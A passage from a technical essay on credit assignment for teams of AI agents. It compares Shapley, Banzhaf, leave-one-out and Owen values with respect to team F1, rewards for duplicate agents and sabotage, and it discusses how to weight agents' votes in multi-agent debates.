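Rewarding each agent's own success improved individual agents but made teams worse. The trained agent's F1 more than doubled when it was tested alone. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* explains this with the rule that an extra claim raises expected F1 only if its chance of being true is more than half the current F1. If the team's F1 is 20%, a claim needs more than a 10% chance of being true to help the team. An agent whose own F1 is 8% needs only more than a 4% chance to help itself, so it benefits from making some claims that hurt the team.

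The full credit combines Shapley shares with the team's reward, which gets a quarter of the weight. Agents also pass half of any positive Shapley share to teammates whose messages they cited. In a separate test where each agent could open only some of the documents, F1 rose by 3.0 points after 20 steps with citation sharing and by 2.5 without it, so the Shapley shares seem to account for most of the benefit.

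The experiment doesn't compare Shapley with leave-one-out. Since both penalize agents for their own false claims, leave-one-out might have improved precision just as much. It could also have discouraged agents from reporting findings that their teammates had already reported, which could have helped or hurt.

### Payment and the copying problem

Efficiency is most useful when there is a fixed amount to pay out, which makes the Shapley value a natural choice.

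But the Shapley value can reward duplication, so owners can gain credit by entering copies of their agents. Suppose A and B have different owners, both know the right answer, and either is enough for the team to succeed. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If A's owner enters an identical copy of A, each of the three agents gets 1/3, so A's owner gets 2/3 in total, although the team does no better.

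*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes training agents on Shapley credit and argues that duplicating another agent's work earns almost no marginal credit. That is true when the copy joins after the original, but the Shapley value also counts orders in which the copy joins first and earns the credit. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* similarly argues that splitting credit for a finding among the agents that report it removes the incentive to copy. Splitting reduces that incentive but doesn't remove it, because an agent that copies one other agent's finding still gets half the credit.

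The Shapley value shares this problem with every rule that treats identical agents equally and distributes the full amount, because any such rule must give each of the three agents 1/3. To prevent copying from being rewarded, we have to give up one of those properties or stop treating each agent as a separate player.

The Banzhaf value includes each teammate with probability 1/2 and gives up efficiency. If an owner adds a copy of an agent, the original adds what it did before when the copy is absent and nothing when it is present. The original's score therefore halves, and the two agents together score what the original did alone. Further copies reduce the owner's total.

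| Agents entered by A's owner | Shapley payment to A's owner | Banzhaf payment to A's owner | Leave-one-out payment to A's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 1/4 | 0 |

This makes the Banzhaf value robust to exact copies, but B's payment still falls from 1/2 to 1/4 after the first copy, and a quarter of the money remains unpaid. If we scale up the payments to distribute all the money, A's owner gets 2/3 again.

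Leave-one-out doesn't reward copying either, but here it gives no agent any credit. It also makes sabotage easy. If A is the only agent with the right answer, it gets the full point, but a rival can reduce A's credit to 0 by entering a copy of A.

Another solution is to treat each owner as one player or to use the Owen value with agents grouped by owner. A's owner then gets 1/2 however many copies it enters, and the payments still add up to the full amount. But this works only if we know who owns each agent. An owner could use several accounts or change the prompts enough to make the copies look different.

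The removal method also affects which kinds of copying earn credit. Repeating a teammate's answer earns credit under vote deletion but not under re-run removal, as in the 3–0 debate. Neither method prevents an owner from entering a second agent that can solve the problem independently.

A second copy of a model may also deserve some payment in a real debate. The two copies can give different answers, and in Hao and colleagues' experiments, a second right answer did far more than the first to correct a mistaken agent. Copying is most serious when the extra agent adds little and costs less to run than its owner gains.

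### Weighting votes

Vote deletion is more relevant than re-run removal for deciding how much an agent's final vote should count, because that depends on how useful the vote is, not how much the agent helped overall. An agent may deserve a lot of credit for persuading its teammates, but once they all agree, giving its vote more weight changes nothing.

Leave-one-out scores make poor weights when the team wins by a wide margin. If four agents are right and one is wrong, removing any one vote leaves the right answer ahead, so all five score 0. The Shapley values, 0.275 for each right agent and −0.1 for the wrong one, at least separate the two groups. Averaging them over many questions could show which agents vote reliably. Ebrahimi and colleagues' credibility system uses contribution scores in roughly this way.

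We may not need a credit score to choose the weights. If we have saved each agent's final answers from past debates with known solutions, we can recount the votes with different weights and test the best weights on new questions. The recounts need no further model calls and directly measure the accuracy of the weighted vote.
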